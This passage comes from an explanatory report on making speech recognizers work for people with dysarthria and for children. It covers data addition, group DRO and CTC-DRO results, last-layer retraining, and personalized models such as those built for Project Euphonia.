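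The closest evidence on whether fine-tuning harms recognition of typical speech comes from the 37 people in the top row of the severity table, whom Whisper already understood well. Whisper's error on their speech fell from 2.4% to 1.9%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so there is no sign of harm. But these people recorded the same kinds of prompts as the people in the training data, so the result provides little evidence about typical speakers in a noisy meeting or on a phone call, which the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

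Developers can limit the risk by mixing typical speech into the fine-tuning data, or by using LoRA and switching the correction off for users who don't need it, which gives those users exactly the original model. But the second option requires a way to identify who needs the correction. A person with a speech disorder would have to change a setting or rely on software to detect the disorder, and if neither happened, they might get the model that works worse for them.

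### Children's speech as a comparison

Adding recordings has helped young children in much the same way. With support from the Gates Foundation, the data science company DrivenData collected English child speech and ran a competition with it in early 2026. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* reports that the best entries made less than half as many word errors as the best existing model for children, and that they converged on fine-tuning the same recognizer, Qwen3-ASR with 1.7 billion parameters. That recognizer was also the most accurate of the 25 unadapted models on dysarthric speech.

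DrivenData then trained and released two open models. The word model learned from 372 hours of speech by more than 3,600 children. The phonetic model writes down the sounds that a child actually made, which could help in screening for speech problems, and its phone error rate is the share of sounds it gets wrong. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives these results by age, with PhoneticXeus, a leading open model, as the comparison for the phonetic model:

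| Age | Word model, WER | PhoneticXeus, phone error | New phonetic model, phone error | Phone errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 66% | 36% | 45% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 52% | 32% | 38% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 44% | 21% | 52% |
| 12 and up | 5% | 42% | 16% | 62% |

Every age group improved, but the youngest children still have about six times the WER of the oldest. The oldest group is an awkward reference point because its recordings are of individual speech sounds instead of ordinary sentences. Children aged 3 to 4 have about three times the WER of those aged 8 to 11. On the phonetic task, the absolute gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 24 to 20 points, but the relative gap grew from 1.6 to about 2.3.

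Some of the remaining difficulty may come from how young children speak. A child who says "tup" for "cup" or "nana" for "banana" has changed or left out sounds that a recognizer uses to identify the word. A model can learn common substitutions from recordings of other children, but it can still pick the wrong word when a child's version sounds like a different word.

### When data from elsewhere makes a model worse

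All these successes used recordings from the group the model was meant to serve. Developers who run out of such recordings may add data from other sources. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) shows that this can reduce both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. More examples usually help, but examples from a different source can also make the training data less representative of the people the model will serve.

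Their main case is a hospital, number 443 in a database of American intensive-care units, that wants to predict which patients will die. Once it has used all its own records, it can add records from other hospitals, whose patients may differ. In a simplified version with one extra source, the mismatch between the training data and the hospital's future patients is:

mismatch = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

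Here n₁ is the number of the hospital's own records and n is the total number of records after the addition. The mismatch with future patients is d₁ for the hospital's own records and d₂ for the added ones. Shen and colleagues note that real measures of mismatch don't usually add up this simply, but they prove that the total mismatch can still rise as data are added if the new source is different enough.

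In a made-up example, the hospital has 1,000 records with a mismatch of 0.05 and adds 9,000 from elsewhere with a mismatch of 0.30. The mismatch of the combined data is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.275, more than five times the original. Predictions improve only if the benefit of having ten times as much data outweighs the increase in mismatch.

Performance can get worse for a small group of patients even if the average improves. If 100 of 1,000 original records came from patients with a rare condition, but only 90 of 9,000 new records do, the group's share of the data falls from 10% to 1.9%. Ordinary training would then give the group about a fifth of its previous weight, even though it has nearly twice as many examples.

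Shen and colleagues recommend estimating how different each source is and adding the most similar first. For speech, diagnosis alone may be a poor guide to similarity. Most of the training data in the 2025 challenge came from people with Parkinson's disease, yet the best systems improved even more for people with ALS. A developer who had excluded the Parkinson's recordings as too different would have discarded most of the available data, so it is safer to test a new source on each group separately before deciding whether to include it.

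## Group DRO, which trains for the worst-served group

A developer who can't collect more data from a small group can still change what training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group the model serves worst, instead of the average loss. In the original experiments on images and text, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points over ordinary training (ERM) and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In speech recognition, the same method often worsened performance on the worst-served language. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) traced this problem to how loss is measured in speech models and largely fixed it.

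### How the weights move

In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the largest group loss:

minimize max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)

Here L_g is the model's average loss on group g's training examples, and G is the number of groups. Only the group with the highest loss affects the objective, regardless of how large the other groups are.

An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. Their version shifts attention gradually. Each group has a weight q_g, the weights add up to 1, and training repeats these steps:

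1. Measure each group's loss L_g on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model to lower the weighted loss, the sum of q_g × L_g.

Suppose there are two groups with equal starting weights, their losses stay at 1 and 2, and η is 0.1. Each step multiplies the ratio of the weights by e^0.1, or about 1.105:

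| Steps | Weight of the easier group | Weight of the harder group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

In real training, the losses change. As the harder group gains weight, the model improves on it, and once another group has the higher loss, weight starts shifting to that group. But if training can't bring the harder group's loss down to the others' level, its weight keeps growing. Even if the losses stayed at 1.9 and 2, the harder group would have over 99% of the weight after 500 steps.

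The extra computation adds less than 5% to training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges for convex losses, which have no local minimum worse than the global one. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularization

Like reweighting, group DRO has nothing left to correct once a model fits every training example, because even the largest group loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared standard training with two ways of preventing a perfect fit: a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and stopping early. These are accuracies on test data:

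| Dataset | Setting | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
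| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. The paper summarizes these results as a failure without mentioning that gain. When regularization prevents a perfect fit, ERM leaves the errors in the rare group, while group DRO spreads them more evenly across groups. The regularization penalty had to be 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. For BERT, the language model used on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

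Low training loss in a small group also doesn't reliably predict how well the model will do on new examples. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. At C = 2, this adds about 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

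Simple reweighting did nearly as well on the image tasks once it had the same regularization. After tuning each method, Sagawa and colleagues got these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting by group size assumes that the rarest group is the hardest, which isn't always true. On MultiNLI, it appears to have overemphasized the rare group to the detriment of others, and it did worse than no correction. Group DRO instead adjusts its weights during training according to each group's loss.

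Even the best fixed weights can fail to minimize the largest loss. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and a non-convex loss. A compromise model has a worst loss of 0.6, while two specialized models each do well on one point and have a loss of 1.0 on the other. Any fixed weighting favors one of the specialized models, but minimizing the largest loss leads to the compromise.

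### Why speech losses are hard to compare

Group DRO works only if a higher loss means worse service. This is often not true for speech recognizers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common training method.

A CTC model divides a recording into short slices and outputs a symbol for each one. There are usually many more slices than letters, and nobody has marked where each letter begins. CTC therefore lets the model repeat a letter or output a blank, and a fixed rule merges the repeats and deletes the blanks. For a recording of "hi" with four slices, h-h-i-blank and blank-h-i-i both reduce to "hi", as do 13 other sequences. CTC adds the probabilities of all sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

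Each sequence's probability is a product of one number per slice, so it shrinks as the recording gets longer, usually faster than the number of valid sequences grows. If we count only the best sequence, a model that gives the right symbol a 98% probability at every slice has a loss of about 2 on a recording with 100 slices and about 6 on one with 300, even though it recognizes both equally well.

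Many of the Spanish recordings that Bartelds and colleagues used were long, and plain group DRO gave Spanish a larger weight even though it was among the best-served languages. Min Nan, a Chinese language, had the opposite problem. In one set of six languages, its recordings averaged 2.6 seconds, compared with 8.1 for Spanish. It was the worst-served language in that set with one of the two models tested, and group DRO raised its character error rate (CER) from 60.8% to 86.6%.

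Noise, speaking style and writing system, as well as length, affect how low the loss can go in each language. As the example with fixed losses shows, a group whose loss can't fall any further will end up with nearly all the weight, even though the model has little left to learn from it.

Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript made the results worse. In the same six languages, group DRO's worst-language CER rose from 86.6% to 91.5% when the researchers divided by the number of slices and to 170.7% when they divided by the number of characters. Dividing also weakens the training signal from long recordings, which contain the most information.

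### A smoother update

CTC-DRO makes two changes. The first is to match the amount of audio across batches, so that each batch holds about 50 seconds of speech from a single language. The algorithm adds up the losses in each batch and updates the weights only after every language has had at least one batch.

It also changes how the weights grow:

q_g ← q_g × exp(ηL_g / (q_g + α)), followed by division by the sum

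The smoothing constant α is a positive number that the developer chooses. Because q_g is now in the denominator, a group's weight grows more slowly the larger it gets. If the losses stay fixed, the weights settle at

q_g = (1 + Gα) × L_g / (sum of all group losses) − α

provided that this gives every group a positive weight. With losses of 1 and 2 and α = 0.5, the weights settle at about 0.17 and 0.83. At that point, the harder group's 2/(0.83 + 0.5) and the easier group's 1/(0.17 + 0.5) both equal 1.5, so neither weight gains on the other. With α = 0.1, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.7. With α = 1, the harder group would take everything, and as α grows further the update approaches plain group DRO.

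### Results in five sets of languages

Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, which share a design but learned from different recordings. They drew five sets of six languages at random, mixing languages that an earlier model had recognized well, badly and in between. Each language had one hour of training speech. For the first two sets, they also trained on all the data available, which varied between languages. "Ordinary" in this table means training without group weights but with the length-matched batches:

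| Set and model | Worst language, ordinary | Worst, group DRO | Worst, CTC-DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Average, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MMS | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| 1, XLS-R | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 2, MMS | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| 2, XLS-R | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
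| 3, MMS | 34.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 15.3% |
| 3, XLS-R | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| 4, MMS | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| 4, XLS-R | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| 5, MMS | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| 5, XLS-R | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% |
| 1, MMS, all data | 67.5% | 96.3% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 37.8% | 22.8% |
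| 1, XLS-R, all data | 92.1% | 90.8% | 67.5% | 35.6% | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| 2, MMS, all data | 66.9% | 105.4% | 48.1% | 19.5% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| 2, XLS-R, all data | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 44.0% | 18.8% |

Plain group DRO raised the average error in all 14 comparisons and the worst-language error in half of them. CTC-DRO lowered the worst-language error in all 14 and the average error in 13. Its largest improvements, 47.1% for the worst language and 32.9% for the average, both come from the last row. In that row, ordinary training had failed almost completely on Cantonese, and the model trained with CTC-DRO still got half the characters wrong.

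The smaller gains are less reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the third set with four random starting points, CTC-DRO beat ordinary training on the worst language in only half the runs with each model. With XLS-R, its worst-language error was slightly higher on average than that of ordinary training. The improvement for XLS-R on the first set held in all four runs.

Both changes to the algorithm were necessary. On the fifth set, removing the smoothing raised XLS-R's worst-language error from 71.5% to 194.2%, and removing the length matching raised it to 115.2%. Training with CTC-DRO took about 1% longer than ordinary training.

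### Gains for one group, losses for others

Bartelds and colleagues found no significant harm to the best-served language in each set. When every language had an hour of speech, the average error for these best-served languages was 3.0% with ordinary training and 3.7% with CTC-DRO. But error rose noticeably for some languages. In the fifth set with MMS, the error for Japanese fell from 90.0% to 57.5%, while the error for German doubled from 5.4% to 10.9%. The error for Hebrew, the second-worst served, rose from 30.2% to 39.2%.

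A larger experiment with 18 languages had more losses of this kind. With XLS-R and all the available data, the worst-language error fell by 23.7%, from 95.5% for Burmese to 72.9% for Min Nan. But the error rose from 9.4% to 21.1% for Guarani and from 7.5% to 26.4% for Swati, a language of southern Africa. The training data for each of these two languages came from a single collection.

A low worst-group error therefore doesn't mean that every small group is better off. Group DRO protects a group only when its error is the highest or close to it, so a rare group with moderate errors can lose training weight to one with severe errors. Swati speakers would have been better off with ordinary training, even though this experiment counts as a success for Group DRO.

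### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a way to help small groups that takes less computation. A developer trains a network normally, discards its final layer, and trains a new one on held-out data while keeping the rest fixed. This can work because a bird classifier often learns to detect both the bird and the background but relies too heavily on the background when it combines them. The original version needs equal numbers of held-out examples from every group, so someone must label the groups in that set, though not in the full training data.

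In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues found that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit still came from better group balance in the data used for retraining.

The researchers first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of all the examples in a class shrink toward a single point. If so, the majority group would determine where that point was, and fresh data would correct the resulting bias. But they saw no clear collapse, even after training for more than three times as long as usual.

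The researchers then varied the balance of groups in both stages, from minority groups 5% the size of the majority groups to groups of equal size, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Some of the earlier success had come from this difference in balance. On Waterbirds, for instance, researchers usually retrained on part of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

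Retraining still has a practical advantage, because developers need to balance only a small dataset. Hill and colleagues also showed that it could repair a model whose first stage had used an unsuitable form of class balancing. But a new last layer can only recombine features the earlier layers already detect, so it is less likely to help with dysarthric speech if those layers don't pick up the differences between a speaker's blurred consonants.

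### Missing labels and too few examples to tune on

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods for image classifiers under less favorable conditions than usual, with little data, very strong spurious correlations, and validation sets as unbalanced as the training sets. They found that labeling groups by hand is often infeasible, and that an automated tool for finding groups worked poorly when the imbalance was severe.

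The shortage of rare examples also made it hard to choose settings. Group DRO's results depend heavily on the penalty and the stopping point, which developers normally choose by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data. If the validation set has only a handful of examples from the worst group, a setting can look best by chance.

Delzer and Bender found that methods based on explaining a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes small changes to a picture until the model's answer flips, then adds such pictures to the training data to break the misleading link. The comparison is less decisive because Bender also led the original paper on that method, and because the study applied group DRO to already biased models instead of using it from the start of training.

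Some methods estimate the groups instead. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for models that predict a missing value in a table by comparing a row with labeled examples. The method groups rows by the similarity of the model's internal representations and applies group DRO to those groups, training only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of one model. In a simulation, labeled rows from the same group contributed 23% of the prediction for a typical row from a small group before training and 56% after. On five real datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose substantially.

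### Group DRO at several model sizes

Most tests of group DRO use one model size. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of Llama language model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label messages between patients and medical staff. The groups are nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or making a decision together, not groups of users.

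The researchers also tested their own variant, STaR-DRO. It tracks a running average of each group's loss, so that one unusual batch has little effect, and it gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult. It never reduces a group's multiplier below 1. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the assigned labels are right with how many of the right labels the model finds:

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
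|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Plain group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by about two points each and raised the largest model's score by 0.8 points. STaR-DRO's gain was also largest at 70 billion parameters. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough spare capacity to use the extra emphasis on hard groups. This would fit the earlier evidence that small models must trade off performance between groups.

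But the evidence for an effect of size is limited. Only the 70-billion-parameter model used 4-bit compression during fine-tuning, so it differed from the others in more than size. On a finer set of 38 labels, STaR-DRO's gain did not change steadily with size. It was 1.2 points for the smallest model, 0.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the largest. The scores are also averages over all labels.

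Measurements of each group's loss suggest that hard groups benefited. In the largest model, STaR-DRO halved the loss on messages in which patients take an active part in their care. This difficult group had the largest gain, but it was not small, since it was the second most common of the nine categories.

In the same table, scaling from 3 to 70 billion parameters with ordinary fine-tuning added 0.4 points, while switching the 3-billion model to STaR-DRO added 1.1. On the 38 finer labels, scaling added more (2.9 points) than STaR-DRO (1.1).

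### What this means for accented and dysarthric speech

Bartelds and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to train speech recognizers more fairly, including one aimed at non-native accents. They consider these methods unsuitable for their problem, partly because the methods need more data than most languages have. They also cite a 2022 study that tried distributionally robust training for recognizing unfamiliar languages and reported negative results. One of its authors was Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, who leads the Speech Accessibility Project.

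The CTC-DRO experiments used languages as groups, so they don't show whether the method would help speakers with dysarthria. The problem it addresses would probably arise for them too. Slow speakers take longer to say the same sentence, which tends to raise the CTC loss even if the recognizer makes no more mistakes. Some severely affected speech may also contain too little information to identify every word. Plain group DRO could then put almost all its weight on recordings that the model can't learn much more from, and too little on recordings of people with moderate dysarthria.

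A group with few speakers would pose a further difficulty. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that group DRO assumes a group's training examples represent the whole group, which is doubtful when there are few of them. Their method therefore also prepares the model for shifts within each group, and allows for larger shifts in smaller groups. When they changed how minority examples were split between the training and test sets, existing robust methods did badly.

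A model could memorize the voices of the four severely affected speakers in TORGO, which would bring that group's training loss close to zero. Group DRO would then reduce the group's weight, even if the model still failed on a fifth severely affected speaker. The corrections by Sagawa and colleagues and Jo and colleagues both depend on the number of examples, so they would treat a thousand recordings from four people as a large group. Counting speakers instead would suit this kind of data better.

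The choice of groups would also matter. Grouping speakers by severity would track error rates more closely than grouping them by diagnosis, but few of the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings have severity ratings.

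## Speech models adapted to one person

People with the same diagnosis and severity can sound very different, so personalization adapts a model to one speaker using that person's own recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) reports that personalization cut the median word error rate (WER) for 432 people with speech disorders from 31% to 4.6%. People with severe dysarthria benefit too, but they need more recordings than others, and recording is often harder for them.

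### Why a model for the whole group can fail one person

*Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025) lists six forms of dysarthria: flaccid, spastic, ataxic, hypokinetic, hyperkinetic and mixed. In flaccid dysarthria, weak muscles can let too much air through the nose. In spastic dysarthria, stiff muscles tend to make speech slow and strained, and in ataxic dysarthria, poor coordination makes its rhythm irregular. These differences mean that some of what a model learns from a speaker with one form is wrong for a speaker with another.

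Hermann and Magimai-Doss (2021), in *Handling acoustic variation in dysarthric speech recognition systems through model combination*, warn that training on more dysarthric speech, which is highly variable, can make a system worse at recognizing typical speakers. They propose combining several models trained on different subsets of the data.

In an experiment from November 2026, described in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, Muller and Roberts trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-ASR on 31 Mandarin speakers with dysarthria and tested them on six others. With the best adapters, the character error rate fell for five of the six but rose from 39.4% to 51.4% for the sixth. The overall rate fell from 32.1% to 29.9%, but this gain was not significant, with an uncertainty range from 6.8 points better to 4.6 points worse.

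Six speakers are too few to rule out a real benefit. On an English collection, adapters for the same model significantly lowered the character error rate (CER), from 42.0% to 32.8%, but the training and test speakers had all read the same list of words. On the Mandarin recordings, the CER of Whisper-small, a weaker model, fell from 77.6% to 53.6%.

The model had not been trained on speech from any of the six Mandarin test speakers, so their voices were as new to it as they would be to a stranger. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, describe how much familiarity helps human listeners. Paulo Condado has cerebral palsy, and strangers have trouble understanding him, but his family and friends do not. Fernando Lobo, who taught Condado more than 25 years ago, couldn't follow his questions then but now understands him almost perfectly.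 The two men reasoned that if people can learn the patterns in Condado's speech, a machine might too.

### Project Euphonia

Google started Project Euphonia in 2019 to make speech recognition work for people with speech disorders. By August 2021, 1,330 people had recorded over a million phrases for it, as Tomanek and MacDonald (2021) report in *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*. Most participants received a list of 1,500 phrases to read at home, such as "Turn on the TV" and "I am hungry".

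Each person in the study by Green and colleagues had recorded at least 300 phrases. For each person, the researchers took a recognizer trained on typical speech and fine-tuned a copy on that person's recordings alone. They updated only five of the eight layers that process sound, which kept the copy from overfitting to so little data. The choice of starting model was critical, and one trained on a large and varied collection of typical speech worked best. Personalization therefore still depends on other people's recordings, which are used to train the starting model.

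With personal models, the median word error rate on short home commands fell from about 89% to 13% for people with severe speech disorders. On average, the models made fewer errors than three speech professionals who transcribed 30 phrases from each person, and their advantage grew with the severity of the disorder. But each model had trained on hundreds of phrases from the person it was transcribing, so a comparison with that person's parent or spouse would be fairer.

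Personalization still left some people with high error rates. Tomanek and MacDonald found that dysarthria from cerebral palsy was especially difficult to model. Some people with mild disorders also got poor results, and they tended to have fewer recordings and more background noise.

### How many recordings are enough

Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, tested how little speech a useful personal model needs. They trained models for 195 Euphonia speakers on random samples of 10 to 250 phrases and on everything each person had recorded, typically about two hours of speech. For home commands, they counted a model as successful if its WER was 15% or lower, the level at which Google Assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly. These are the shares of speakers whose model succeeded:

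| Severity | Speakers | No recordings | 10 phrases (under 1 minute) | 50 phrases (about 4 minutes) | 250 phrases (about 18 minutes) | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Four minutes of speech was enough for nearly everyone with a mild disorder but for only about a quarter of those with a severe one. The gap in success rates between the two groups was 35 percentage points without recordings, 66 points with 50 phrases and 30 points with all recordings. A product that asks everyone for the same few phrases could therefore help all its users but widen the gap between them.

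Conversation was harder, and only 52% of severely affected speakers got a successful model, even with a more lenient target of 20% WER and all their recordings. Tobin and Tomanek also recorded 15 people talking freely about a topic of their choice. Training on 50 read phrases removed an average of 34% of the errors on this speech, and training on 250 removed 45%.

People who tire easily may have lower success rates than these, because everyone in the study managed to record more than 1,000 phrases. Starting and stopping each recording also takes time, and earlier Euphonia participants needed four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases. At that pace, 50 phrases take about 8 to 14 minutes and 250 take 40 to 70 minutes.

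Small amounts of data also helped when models were trained on the user's own device. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021), training on 50 phrases from each of 100 speakers raised the median success rate on home commands from 40% to 81%.

### A few examples at the time of use

*The Universal Personalizer* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model parameters for every user instead of training a separate model for each person. The model receives a few recordings of the speaker, with correct transcripts, along with the new recording to transcribe.

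The researchers built the model by training Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's general-purpose model, to learn from examples of a person's speech. Each training prompt contained ten recordings and transcripts from one person, followed by another recording from the same person. Only errors on that last recording counted toward the loss. The researchers mixed these prompts in equal proportion with single recordings that had no examples, so that the model would also work for new users. The recordings came from Euphonia and the Speech Accessibility Project.

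This table gives WER on Euphonia speakers who were not in the training data. The model in the middle column learned from single Euphonia recordings only:

| Examples from the speaker | Gemini before this training | Trained on single recordings | Trained on both kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 16.0% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 19.1% | 10.2% |
| 19 | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.5% |

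Most of the benefit came from the first five examples. To check that the model was adapting to the speaker, Agarwal and colleagues replaced these with five examples from other people, and WER rose from 16.3% to 18.8%. Examples of the speaker's own speech therefore helped in a way that the written clinical profiles tested by Moure and colleagues did not.

On the first test of the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge, ten examples of a speaker lowered Gemini's word error rate (WER) from 7.5% to 5.3%, compared with about 6% for the winning team. On the second test, Gemini's WER was 9.5%, worse than the winner's 8.1%. The winning model had no examples of the test speakers, and it beat Gemini on the first test when neither had examples. On a larger version of that test, Gemini's WER with ten examples was 8.8%, so the 5.3% figure depends on the choice of recordings.

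The system still makes many errors on severe dysarthria. This table compares it with an earlier Google model that does not adapt to the speaker:

| Severity | Earlier model | Gemini with 19 examples | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7.3% | 4.2% | 42% |
| Moderate | 19.6% | 11.2% | 43% |
| Severe | 31.3% | 26.7% | 15% |

The absolute gap between mild and severe dysarthria shrank slightly, from 24.0 to 22.5 points, but the relative gap grew from 4.3 to 6.4. Training a separate model for each user remains more accurate, with a WER of 11.3% on one set of Euphonia recordings, compared with 13.9% for Gemini with 19 examples.

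If only large general-purpose models can learn a voice from a few examples, scale would indirectly help people with rare speech patterns. The untrained Gemini model made a quarter fewer errors when given 19 examples, which offers some support for this. But the researchers tried other people's recordings only on the trained model, so the untrained one may have improved partly because it saw what a correct answer looked like.

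The training required little data. After training on 1,000 prompts, ten examples lowered WER from 22.6% to 14.8%. Agarwal and colleagues expect their method to work with other audio-language models, but they tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing whether the ability depends on model size would require the same training on several sizes of one model. The researchers also acknowledge that such a model costs more to run than a small personal recognizer.

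### Many hours from one speaker

Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, went to the other extreme and collected about 100 hours from one person. The speaker is a German whose dysarthria comes from a viral brain disease. The speaker read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours, then used the adapted recognizer in a phone app and corrected its mistakes, which added 8.8 hours of everyday speech. These are the WERs for Whisper large-v3:

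| Training recordings | Read speech | Everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All read speech, 89.8 hours | | 7.8% |
| All read speech and corrections, 98.6 hours | 9.7% | |

(The paper's abstract could be taken to mean that the 7.8% model had also trained on the corrections, but the main text attributes it to the read speech alone.)

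For read speech, most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of recordings. For everyday speech, increasing the recorded reading from 22.5 to 89.8 hours halved the remaining errors. Testing the model only on read fairy tales would therefore have understated the benefit of recording more.

With the same recordings, Qwen3-ASR's error rate on read speech fell only to 14% to 16%, although it had narrowly beaten Whisper in the earlier comparison of unadapted models. The best model before adaptation is therefore not always the best one to adapt, though this result comes from a single voice. Adapting Whisper with LoRA produced 15% to 39% more errors than updating all of its parameters with the same amount of data.

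Condado and Lobo provide a rare comparison of two model sizes before and after personalization. Condado recorded 765 samples in Portuguese, 3 hours and 22 minutes in all, and adapted Whisper to his own voice with LoRA on a desktop computer. Lobo wrote 100 new sentences for the test without seeing the training sentences:

| Model | Parameters | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 0.77 billion | 49.2% | 17.0% |
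| Whisper large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The larger model was better both before and after adaptation, but its lead shrank from 18.8 to 4.6 points. The adapted medium model also made far fewer errors than the unadapted large one, so adapting to a few hours of Condado's speech reduced errors more than doubling the parameters did. The remaining lead may not come from size, because large-v3 had also trained on about seven times as much audio.

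Condado and Lobo turned the result into a phone app that repeats Condado's words in a synthetic voice, after an average delay of 1.85 seconds. Condado uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas. The app works only in Portuguese and is noticeably worse in noisy places. Condado's English is so much harder to understand that even Lobo can barely follow it, so they plan to translate the Portuguese transcripts instead of training an English model.

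### What products offer

In November 2021, Google opened testing of Project Relate, an Android app that builds a personal speech model (9to5Google, 2021). Users record at least 500 phrases and can then have the app transcribe their speech, repeat it in a synthetic voice or type what they say. The app no longer accepts new users, according to Google's *Help center*. Google also warns that it may not work well for people whose closest friends and family can't understand them, and that it becomes less useful if a person's voice is changing quickly.

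Project Euphonia has also stopped collecting recordings. Google's *FAQ* refers people who want to take part to the Speech Accessibility Project and offers developers open-source tools for training personal models. Condado and Lobo point out that these tools are for developers, not the people who will use the models, and that the tools rely on cloud services by default.

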